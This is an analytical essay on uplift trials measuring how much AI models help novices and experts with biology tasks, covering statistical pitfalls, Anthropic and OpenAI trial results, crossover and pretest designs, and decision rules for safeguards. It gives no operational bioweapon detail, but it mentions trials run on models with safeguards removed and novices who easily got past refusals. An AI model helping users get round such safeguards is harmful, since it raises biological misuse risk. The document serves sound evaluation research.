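### Points, ratios and ceilings

Whether novices or experts gain more from AI help depends on how researchers measure the gain. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 17% and experts' from 50% to 75%. Experts gain about twice as many percentage points (25 against 12), but novices have the larger relative gain, since their rate more than triples while the experts' rises by half.

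A maximum score also limits how large a ratio can be. Ho and Berg (2025) noticed this in Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, which they discuss in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* The internet-only baseline was 25%, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold gain, which would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible gain from that baseline is fourfold, and a group of experts who started at 50% could at most double their score. Comparing ratios will therefore tend to make novices look like the main beneficiaries.

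### Novices and the models they used

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that novices can gain a lot. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written biology questions over two months, with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, usually did one coding task each, either with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

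That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so people with AI were right about three and a half times as often. They did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper, so there was less for a model to find.

Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert results. On virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology techniques, with about 33% to the novices' 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices could take up to 90, so extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

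The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, AI alone scored about 60%, compared with 42% for novices with AI.

Novices with AI scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while the best model alone scored 21%. This is weak evidence that people added something, because the set had only 18 questions and 28% corresponds to five right answers, about one more than the best model's rate would give. A few participants had also found some of the questions online, so the team stopped collecting answers early.

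### What the gap implies for skilled users

On the molecular biology questions, someone who copied the model's answers would have scored about twice as high as the average novice with AI. Novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. 83% of them tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to do better. On tests like these, a practised user with no biology training could gain far more than the average participant did by knowing when to trust the model. This supports the tail argument, but with skilled AI users in the tail instead of skilled biologists.

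In biology, test scores suggest that novices have more to gain from AI than experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices without AI scored 10%, experts without AI 31%, and the average model 41%. Copying the average model's answers would therefore add 31 points to a novice's score but only 10 to an expert's. To gain as much as a novice, an expert would have to score well above the model by recognising which of its answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not give AI to any experts, so their trial did not test whether experts can do that. The trial also provides little evidence about how gains vary between people, because the same ten people answered all the written questions.

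In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, experts gained more from AI than students did, but only the experts had the version without refusals. Their larger gain could come from skill, the less restricted model or chance. Refusals seem to have mattered less in the later trial, where about 90% of the novices with AI reported no difficulty getting past safeguards.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic began its trials with novices and has since concentrated on biologists with doctorates. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design of the Opus 4 trial. Contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The model had its safeguards removed. From a baseline of 25%, the 2.5-fold gain with Opus 4 would mean a score of about 63%.

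The later trials asked biologists without weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic published the results in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran on it.)

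| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, with 11 people in its control group) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The trial of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had only six people in its control group. It produced 33 protocols, five of which came from the model working alone, so 28 people took part.

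Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, so experts probably gained from the model. But a trial this small tends to exaggerate any gain it detects. With 12 people in one group and six in the other, the true gain would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, which shows how unstable averages of ten people are. The schedules also differed, as the Opus 4.5 group spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

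Anthropic reported that biologists with Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high as biologists without AI, and that novices with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as novices without AI. These ratios don't reliably show which group gained more, because the two trials used different models, tasks and rubrics, and a group that starts from a higher score has less room to multiply it.

On average, Mythos Preview had slightly fewer critical failures working alone than biologists had with its help. Even people with doctorates did not improve the model's average performance, much like the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

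Some biologists may have improved on what the model produced alone. The model's five solo runs scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the 12 biologists who used it, so about two biologists beat the best run. The best protocol by a biologist had two critical failures, while the solo runs had three to five. This fits the tail argument, but chance could easily produce it. If people and solo runs were equally good, the best of the 17 protocols would still come from a person 71% of the time, because people wrote 12 of them.

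A second trial of Mythos Preview focused on the best individual result. Ten biologists with access to the model had up to 16 hours to construct a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one had produced a credible plan to which the model had contributed much. None did, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as 26% among similar people.

Specialists in biological defence and virology who used the same model produced largely feasible scenarios. But Anthropic notes that experts can already produce such plans, so their success is weak evidence that the model helped them much.

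### Specialists and generalists

Anthropic has also tested whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes an exercise in which six biologists each worked with someone skilled at using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not, so the pairs differed mainly in their knowledge of the subject.

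Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But if specialist knowledge had no effect on scores, the top two pairs would both be generalists one time in five, and the result is not much less likely if specialists had a slight advantage. Also, no pair worked without AI, so the trial can't rule out that specialists had little advantage on this task to begin with.

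The ranking changed when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, although the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan. Specialists still noticed technical details that the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes.

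Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with 16 participants in each of two new scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the results for one scenario, in which specialists in viruses that infect bacteria wrote the highest-rated report. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Together, these exercises are evidence against a very large advantage for specialists who use AI on design tasks of a day or two, but they are far too small to rule out a moderate one. They also compare final results rather than gains from AI, so a specialist and a generalist with equal results may have gained very different amounts.

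Expert testing has not established who gains most from AI help. Several testers of Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, though one warned that this impression may arise partly because people miss errors outside their own field. Anthropic concluded nearly the opposite from chemistry tests of Mythos 5, finding that users with more expertise got more out of the model. For Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not replace the scarcest experts, but criticises the company for relying on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten people.

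### Why long tasks may favour experts

The results may conflict because catching errors matters more as a task gets longer. A missed error affects only one answer on a single question but can ruin everything that follows in a long procedure. Anthropic observed with Mythos 5.1 that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while other users carried them forward.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A procedure has ten steps, and each must go right on the first try. AI helps novices much more than experts on each step.

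| | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 50% | 0.1% |
| Novice with AI | 80% | 11% |
| Expert without AI | 90% | 35% |
| Expert with AI | 95% | 60% |

AI help raises the chance of success on one step by 30 percentage points for novices and 5 for experts, but it raises the chance of finishing the whole procedure by 11 points for novices and 25 for experts. A benchmark made of separate questions would correctly show that novices gain more per question, but someone who used it to forecast the whole procedure would wrongly expect novices to gain more there too, at least in percentage points. Novices still gain far more in relative terms, since their chance of finishing rises about 110-fold. They would also account for most of the extra successes if at least three novices tried for every expert.

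The example assumes that steps are independent and that nobody can retry, which exaggerates the effect of small errors. Real attackers could repeat a failed step, but this helps only if they can tell which step failed, and experts are again better at that.

Evidence from ordinary office work fits this explanation. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks that were outside their own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it on three tasks, but they did not match expert data scientists. In the biology trial, by contrast, novices beat experts on questions that the models could often answer alone. People of all skill levels can end up near a model's score when it can do the whole task, but their own knowledge still matters when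 it can't.

Better models could change who benefits. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 handle badly written prompts better than models from mid-2025, which should help unskilled users most. If models also make fewer errors, experts will have fewer to catch. Expertise would then remain an advantage longest on tasks where models are still unreliable, which are also the tasks with the least trial data.

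### Subgroups in the wet-lab trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues could in principle show whether stronger novices gain more from AI in a real laboratory. The team tested whether the effect of AI varied with four participant characteristics. They planned three of these tests before seeing results by arm and added the fourth, on YouTube use, later. They ran all four only on cell culture because so few people completed the harder tasks.

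| Characteristic | p-value for a difference in AI's effect |
|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 |
| Earlier biology experience | 0.27 |
| Earlier experience with language models | 0.12 |
| YouTube searches | 0.38 |

None of the tests found that one group gained more from AI than another, but they could have missed all but very large differences. Suppose the team had split its participants into a stronger and a weaker half, each with a 55% success rate without AI. If AI raised the stronger half's rate to 75% and the weaker half's to 62%, the stronger half would gain nearly three times as much, yet a two-sided test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. For a 75% chance of detection, AI would have to raise one half's rate to 85% and lower the other's to 46%.

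Tests that use each person's exact score have somewhat more power than tests that split people into halves, but the result for reasoning is still very imprecise. Each step up the reasoning scale multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the internet arm and by 1.84 in the AI arm. These figures are almost identical, and comparing them directly gives a p-value of 0.90. The results therefore don't show that AI made reasoning ability less important, even though only the internet arm's figure was statistically significant.

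The ratio of the two figures is 0.94, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.3, calculated from the published intervals. AI's effect on the odds of success could therefore more than double with each step up the scale, or shrink by about 60%. The estimate fits the uniform gain scenario, in which AI adds the same amount for everyone, but the interval is also consistent with AI helping the most able participants far more or far less than the rest.

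People who used the models more heavily did not succeed significantly more often. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Even a precise result would be hard to interpret, because people may use a model heavily when they are good at using it or when they are stuck.

The tests also cover too low a range of skill and difficulty to support a claim about the tail. All the participants were novices, so the tests compared people with very little biology experience to people with slightly more. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, so that task did not require exceptional ability. RAND's cybersecurity trial has a similar limit, since its 157 participants represented lower-skilled attackers, not specialists.

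### What people learn from working with AI

Trials of a few hours or days also miss any difference in how much people learn. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (2026) reports an experiment by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. It enrolled 133 patent lawyers, of whom 91 completed the full protocol. Lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote better drafts, by 0.34 SD after ten days and 0.38 SD after 90. Later, everyone reviewed an application without AI. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience had improved at this, while junior lawyers showed no average gain and their results varied more.

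Wiles and colleagues likewise found no evidence that their consultants could answer technical questions any better once they no longer had access to ChatGPT. In both studies, people working outside their experience produced better work with AI but did not, on average, improve at doing it without AI.

Patent law is very different from laboratory work, and an attacker could keep using the model. But if experienced people learn more from working with AI, their advantage over novices could grow over months of practice. In Righetti's estimates, most of the expected successes come from people who persist for at least a year, and a difference that builds up over that time would barely appear in a two-day planning trial.

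## What better trial designs would buy, and what they cost

Much of the noise in a small trial comes from differences between participants, and researchers can remove some of it without recruiting more people. They can also get more information from each participant, or recruit people more like the capable and determined few whom an average does not reflect. Each of these methods costs more money, requires extra assumptions or limits how widely the result applies.

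### Comparing people with themselves

In the simplest crossover trial, half the participants work with AI first and then without it, and the other half do the reverse. Someone who is good at the task tends to score well both times, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of that person's advantage. How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between people's scores with AI and their scores without it. For *N* participants in total, the variance of the estimated effect (its squared standard error) is

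**separate arms: 4 × SD² / N**

**crossover: 2 × SD² × (1 − ρ) / N**

*Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) shows that a crossover trial needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a parallel-group trial for the same power, where ρ is the correlation between a participant's outcomes under the two conditions.

The invented trial had 50 novices and an SD of 20 points, which gave a standard error of 5.7 points. If the correlation between a person's two scores (ρ) is 0.5, a crossover trial with the same 50 people has a standard error of 2.8 points. The minimum detectable effect falls from 14 points to 7, and the chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points rises from 41% to 88%. A trial with separate arms would need 200 people to reach the same precision.

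A crossover trial needs fewer people partly because everyone does two tasks. If ρ were zero, it would need half as many people but just as many completed tasks, so there would be just as much grading. The design is most useful when recruiting more people is harder than getting more hours from each, as with experts. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, which compared separate groups of biologists, could reliably detect only gains of about 1.5 SD or more. If all 18 biologists had worked in both conditions and ρ was 0.5, it could have reliably detected a gain of about 0.7 SD, but each biologist would have had to work 32 hours instead of 16.

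The correlation between people's scores with and without AI will be low if AI changes who does well, which is also when an average hides the most variation between people. A crossover trial with several tasks in each condition could at least estimate how much gains vary from person to person. With only one task in each condition, researchers can't tell whether a person's large gain came from AI or from chance.

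### What people cannot unlearn

Participants who work with AI first may remember the model's explanations when they later work without it, whereas a drug wears off. Practice also makes everyone better the second time, but this effect cancels out if half the participants start with AI and half without. It shrinks the measured gain from AI for those who started with it and inflates the gain equally for those who started without it. In Amazon's study, everyone who worked twice began without AI, so the practice effect could not cancel out.

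Effects of the AI itself that persist after people stop using it do not cancel out. Statisticians call these effects carry-over. Shi and Ye developed their analysis around an HIV-prevention trial in which participants used a monthly vaginal ring for six months and daily pills for another six, in either order. Habits from the first product could affect how well people used the second. A waiting period lets a drug leave the body, but it does much less to remove habits or knowledge.

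Suppose AI adds 8 points, and people who use it first keep 4 of them when they later work without it. Their measured gain is 4 points and the other half's is 8, so the trial estimates 6. With 50 people and a ρ of 0.5, power falls from 88% to 68%, which is still higher than with separate arms. The last column of the table shows how much of the effect carry-over can remove from the estimate before separate arms become the better choice.

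| ρ | Participants needed, compared with separate arms | Minimum detectable effect with 50 people | Share of the effect that carry-over can hide before the advantage is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 8.3 points | 41% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7.0 points | 50% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 5.4 points | 61% |

Shi and Ye expect carry-over to be small compared with most treatment effects, but this is less safe to assume when the treatment consists of explanations. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that consultants did better on technical questions after losing access to ChatGPT, so carry-over may be minor in tasks of a few hours. A trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran can't use a crossover, though, because people who have spent eight weeks learning to keep cells alive can't become novices again.

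Carry-over of this kind makes AI look less helpful than it is. It will not cause false alarms, but it can hide a danger, and recruiting more people does not correct the estimate. If relying on AI instead leaves people worse at working alone, the trial will overestimate the benefit. Giving people a different task in each condition stops them from reusing answers, but they can still reuse skills. The five tasks in OpenAI's study were different enough that each participant could have done some with GPT-4 and some without.

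### Testing ability first

Researchers can also give everyone a test before random assignment and adjust the final scores for the test results. If the test has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − *r*², by the formula in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials*. In a worked example in *Power Analysis and Sample Size Planning in ANCOVA Designs*, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the total from 63 people to 48.

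In the invented trial, a test with that correlation would lower the minimum detectable effect from 14 points to 12, and one with a correlation of 0.7 would lower it to 10. These reductions are much smaller than a crossover offers, but the test carries no risk of carry-over from AI because people take it before they get the model.

Good predictors of success are hard to find among novices because most of them know similarly little. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the odds of success at cell culture in the internet arm nearly doubled with each step up a nonverbal reasoning scale. If one step is one standard deviation, the correlation between reasoning score and success is roughly 0.3, and adjusting for the score would reduce the required sample by about a tenth. A short practice task, scored like the real one, would probably predict success better but would add grading work.

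Combining the two methods adds little. Shi and Ye find that adjusting for baseline characteristics usually improves a crossover trial only modestly, since comparing people with themselves already removes most of the variation a pretest would explain. No pretest can help much when only nine people achieve the outcome.

### Getting more from each participant

A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish someone who failed at the last step from someone who never started. Hong and colleagues recorded the furthest step each participant reached and analysed these data with a model that assumes AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor. If that assumption holds, progress at every step helps to estimate that factor.

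The gain in power can be large. With 6.6% of people succeeding without AI, a trial needs about 320 people per arm to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If the trial instead measured five levels of progress, and participants were spread evenly over them, about 80 per arm would be enough, almost exactly the number the team had.

But this fourfold saving depends on AI helping equally at every step, and the trial gives some reason to doubt this. The AI arm was ahead at every step of molecular cloning except the last. It also did better on every task's preregistered milestone except the one for virus production. A model that helps people start but not finish would still produce a positive estimate. Greater progress is therefore good evidence that AI has some effect, but weaker evidence that more people would eventually succeed.

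If everyone can attempt the later steps, as the Los Alamos team recommended, researchers can measure AI's effect on those steps directly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* goes further and recommends separate measures of how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failure. That would show where AI helps, though each new measure adds another statistical test to correct for.

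Pooling several tasks in one Bayesian model also yields more information from each participant, provided that AI has similar effects on the tasks. If the effects differ, adding participants cannot make up for it. For example, if AI's effect typically varies by about 35% from one task to the next, even testing an unlimited number of people on five tasks would leave the prediction for a sixth uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. For a central estimate of 1.42, the range would be about 0.75 to 2.7, hardly narrower than the interval Hong and colleagues reported.

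Results can also depend on the choice of statistical model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent analysts reanalysed published data. Their conclusions agreed with the original ones 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses came close to the original numbers. Hong and colleagues chose their pooled model after seeing the results. Researchers running a future trial could register their model beforehand, which would at least remove the suspicion that they picked a convenient one.

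### Aiming at the most capable

None of this makes an average novice resemble a dangerous person. For that, researchers would have to choose different participants or prepare them differently.

Screening can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose 1% of ordinary volunteers can complete a task and AI raises that to 2%. A trial would need more than 1,800 people per arm to detect the change. If a perfect test picked out the most able tenth, AI would raise their success rate from 10% to 20%, and about 155 people per arm would be enough. With a more realistic test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the trial would need nearly 500 per arm. Researchers would also have to test ten people for each one they kept. Amazon's experience suggests this would be hard, since Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527.

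Changing how participants are paid is a cruder way to make them behave more like a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, but hourly pay gives them little reason to persist with a failing experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that the right incentives may change performance dramatically. Paying for success could also raise the base rate, which would increase the power of a pass-or-fail trial.

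However, a large bonus gives people in the internet arm a reason to cheat. If a fifth of them secretly used AI and gained as much as the AI arm did, the measured effect would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need 56% more people to keep the same power. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two arms and an amnesty after the study, in which people could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty can show how much cheating there was, but removing everyone who confesses could bias the comparison, because the people who cheat to win a bonus may be the most determined in that arm.

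Trials could also give participants more specific training, such as how to ask a model about a photograph of their cells. The four-hour chatbot course in the wet-lab trial used general exercises and no examples from the study. Participants' use of the models afterward ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Both arms took the course. If only the AI arm had taken it, the trial would have measured the combined effect of AI and training.

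All three changes alter what a trial measures. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users can exploit a model today with how well they could after a few years of practice. A trial with screened, well-paid and trained participants is more informative about the second, and its result should not be quoted as the effect on an ordinary novice. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, at least for some trials, because a release decision has to cover the years in which people learn to use a model.

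### Money, staff and experts

The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In his essay for METR, Righetti argues that the total is comparable to the cost of a good biology benchmark. He puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but he points out that models now beat most of them within months.

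Righetti thinks the bigger obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 people who were free for eight weeks.

Most of the costs were fixed, so a trial four times as large would cost less than four times as much. This favors a few large trials over many small ones. Righetti adds that once a team has recruited its participants, letting them use another model is straightforward. But splitting participants between models makes each comparison less precise. If Hong and colleagues had split their AI arm between two models, the standard error of each model's comparison with the internet arm would have been about 23% larger.

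Trials with experts are harder to run. Righetti notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that the work needs closer oversight. One practitioner studying AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Trials of attack planning also need expert graders, and Gupta and colleagues list the cost of grading as a limit on repeating their study.

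### Hazardous knowledge

Some trials should not be large because each participant might learn something dangerous, which is partly why OpenAI kept its study to 100 people. It vetted them, supervised their sessions and, for security, disabled the model's browsing and data-analysis tools. These precautions and the five-hour limit made the test less like real misuse, since an attacker has more time and can use whatever tools are available. OpenAI doubts that the time limit mattered much within the study, because only two people failed to finish.

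Trials of harmless laboratory work, like that of Hong and colleagues, largely avoid this problem, so researchers can enroll as many participants as the budget allows. They can't do that in trials of realistic attack planning. Crossover designs and baseline tests are especially valuable in those trials because they add precision without teaching more people how to plan an attack.

Trial designs that target the tail increase the risk of misuse. A trial that selected the most capable volunteers, paid them to succeed and trained them for months would give a small group of people the skills it was meant to study. Using harmless proxies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because general laboratory skills can also be used to cause harm.

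Secrecy also prevents other teams from using a study to plan sample sizes or combining its results with those of other studies. For security or commercial reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners. The practitioners proposed advisory boards and tiered access, with full details for vetted readers and a summary for everyone else.

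### Models that change during a trial

Participants in the wet-lab trial gained access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The result therefore reflects a changing set of models. This did not bias the comparison between arms, because everyone in the AI arm got the new models at the same time. Paskov and colleagues consider it more serious when participants have different versions at the same time, because they then don't all receive the same treatment.

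Researchers may not know that a model has changed. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name was the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Both the practitioners and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend using the same model version throughout a study. Only the developer can guarantee that, so an independent trial would need the developer's cooperation.

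Using a fixed model version makes a trial's results easier to interpret, but they go out of date sooner. The wet-lab trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Longer trials measure persistence and learning better, but the models they test are older by the time anyone can act on the findings.

### Trials on a regular schedule

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that research teams keep reinventing the same methods. They proposed shared task libraries, which would spread the cost of design and piloting and make results easier to compare across trials. Paskov's team approached 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials.

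Some of their other ideas are poorly suited to studying misuse. One was to treat companies' gradual product launches as natural experiments, comparing people who get a model early with those who get it late. That could work for office productivity, but real attacks are far too rare for such a comparison. Another was to pilot tasks with AI agents in place of people. This could catch badly written instructions, but it would probably not have shown Hong and colleagues how few novices would manage molecular cloning.

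Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months, separate from product releases, which deals with the timing problem most directly. Four new frontier models came out while his own trial was running. He suggests that AI companies could pool the funding or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at the wet-lab trial's price.

A regular series of trials would also give a better estimate of how often people succeed without AI. After four trials of the same size, about 300 people would have attempted the core tasks with only the internet. If 6.6% of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate would be about 4% to 10%, compared with 3% to 14% from one trial. Planners could then choose sample sizes for later trials with much more confidence.

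The AI arms would be harder to combine, because each would have used different models. Comparing a new AI arm with internet arms from earlier years would also be risky, since volunteers and search engines change over time. In a footnote to his METR essay, Righetti raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. If it kept assigning some of them to the internet arm, every model would have a comparison group from the same period, and the team would not have to set up a new trial for each one.

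## How to decide when a trial is inconclusive

Better trials would narrow the range of plausible effects, but companies will often have to decide about a model before one can finish. They need a way to choose safeguards when the results fit both a harmless model and a dangerous one.

### Which mistake to guard against

A developer can misread a trial by seeing a danger that isn't there (a false positive), which leads to unneeded safeguards, or by missing a real one (a false negative). Ordinary significance tests set a fixed limit only on the rate of false positives. In its 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI pointed out that many modern statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, whereas for model risk a false negative may do far more harm. It wanted the study to work as a tripwire, which requires few false negatives. Yet OpenAI judged its results with a Bonferroni correction, which makes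 false negatives more likely.

Suppose a trial finds a risk ratio of 1.4 with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6, much like the pooled estimate from the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues. If AI really doubled the success rate, a trial this precise would miss the effect 34% of the time in a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. Raising the level to 20% would cut the misses to 11%, but would produce four times as many false alarms when AI has no effect. The better level depends on how harmful a missed effect would be compared with a false alarm, which can't be settled by statistics.

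### Three rules and one result

Under a *significance rule*, the developer adds safeguards only if the trial finds a statistically significant increase. The one-sided p-value here is 0.16, so the developer adds none. Amazon's requirement of two significant gains of a minimum size is a stricter version of this rule.

Under an *exclusion rule*, the developer adds safeguards unless the whole interval lies below a stated danger level. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because drug researchers use it to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. An equivalence test also sets a lower limit, which a misuse trial doesn't need. Here the interval's upper end lies between a doubling and a tripling, so the developer adds safeguards if the danger level is a doubling but not if it is a tripling.

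Under an *expected-loss rule*, the developer adds safeguards if

**chance that the effect is dangerous × loss from missing it > cost of the safeguards**

Suppose a doubling is dangerous and missing it would cost 20 times as much as the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, the developer should act when the chance of at least a doubling is above 5%. That chance depends on the trial and on a prior, meaning what the developer believed about the effect beforehand. With no prior view either way, the chance after the trial is 14%. For a sceptic who began 95% sure that the true ratio lay between a half and 2, it is 1.7%.

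| Rule | Assumption | Result | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | One-sided test at the 5% level | p = 0.16 | No |
| Exclusion | A doubling is dangerous | Interval extends past 2 | Yes |
| Exclusion | Only a tripling is dangerous | Interval ends below 3 | No |
| Expected loss | No prior view | 14% chance of a doubling | Yes |
| Expected loss | Sceptical prior | 1.7% chance of a doubling | No |

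If the loss from missing a doubling were 100 times the loss from adding the safeguards, the sceptic would add them too. The expected-loss rule makes people state what they disagree about, but they have to get the prior and the losses from outside the trial.

The significance rule is not always the most lenient. A very large trial might find a ratio of 1.3 with an interval from 1.1 to 1.5. The significance rule would then require safeguards because the increase is statistically significant, but an exclusion rule set at a doubling would not.

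### How large a gain is dangerous

If nobody sets the danger level before the trial, a company that sees an interval ending at 2.6 can decide that only a tripling matters.

There is no generally accepted level at which a result counts as dangerous. OpenAI had none in 2024, and thought the right level probably changes as people gain access to technology that can turn online information into a physical threat. A ratio also means little without a base rate, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance is very different from doubling a 5% chance.

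Developers do not agree on what to compare a model's assistance against. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the middle tier for chemical and biological risk as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, without giving a number. OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the tools of 2023 as its baseline for Claude Opus 4. In an actual trial, participants in the internet-only arm use whatever is online at the time.

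For that model, Anthropic gave a fivefold threshold for significant additional risk and concluded from its analysis of possible attacks that a gain of up to 2.8-fold would keep risk acceptable. It applied similar limits to its trial of written plans and considered this cautious because writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out.

The 2.53-fold gain with Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. A rule requiring the whole 95% interval to fall below 2.8 would have given the same answer. The average scores were 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without it, each plus or minus 13 points. The upper end of the interval for the ratio is about 3.6 if those 13 points are standard deviations, and about 4.4 if they are 95% margins of error.

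For Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.7, the same calculations give upper limits of about 2.5 and 3.0, so whether an exclusion rule would have cleared the model depends on what the published margins mean. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards, partly because outside experts had found it clearly less capable than Opus 4.

An expected-loss calculation doesn't need a sharp danger level if the loss grows with the effect. With no prior view, the invented trial implies an average increase of 48% in successes. This is above the estimate of 40% because ratios can be much further above the estimate than below it. Righetti's central estimate of the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic, without a very helpful model, is 0.15%. A 48% rise in that chance would add about 7 expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 10,000 people, and about 700 if it killed a million.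 The expected loss therefore depends mostly on the severity of an epidemic, which no uplift trial measures.

### Why small trials favour caution

A trial too small to detect anything leads to a release without extra safeguards under a significance rule, but to extra safeguards under an exclusion rule. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to run a small trial under a significance rule and a large one under an exclusion rule. This is a good argument for the exclusion rule, since the company controls the size of the trial.

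But the trials would have to be very large. The table gives the rough sizes needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a dangerous gain when AI makes no difference. It assumes a 6.6% success rate without AI, as in the wet-lab trial.

| Gain treated as dangerous | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | about 1,350 |
| 2-fold | about 460 |
| 3-fold | about 180 |
| 5-fold | about 90 |

Ruling out a doubling of success would cost about $11 million at the wet-lab trial's average cost per participant, though the real figure would be lower because many costs are fixed. A model with a small but tolerable effect is even harder to clear. If AI truly multiplied success by 1.3, ruling out a doubling would take about 1,050 people per arm.

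### Models that nobody can clear

If a developer treats every inconclusive result as dangerous and can afford only inconclusive trials, it can never clear a model. The trials would then cost money without affecting any decision.

Anthropic (2026) calls a similar problem a "zone of ambiguity". Quick tests of biological knowledge no longer support a strong argument that the risk from its models is low, but they don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported the wet-lab trial to get better evidence and still found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

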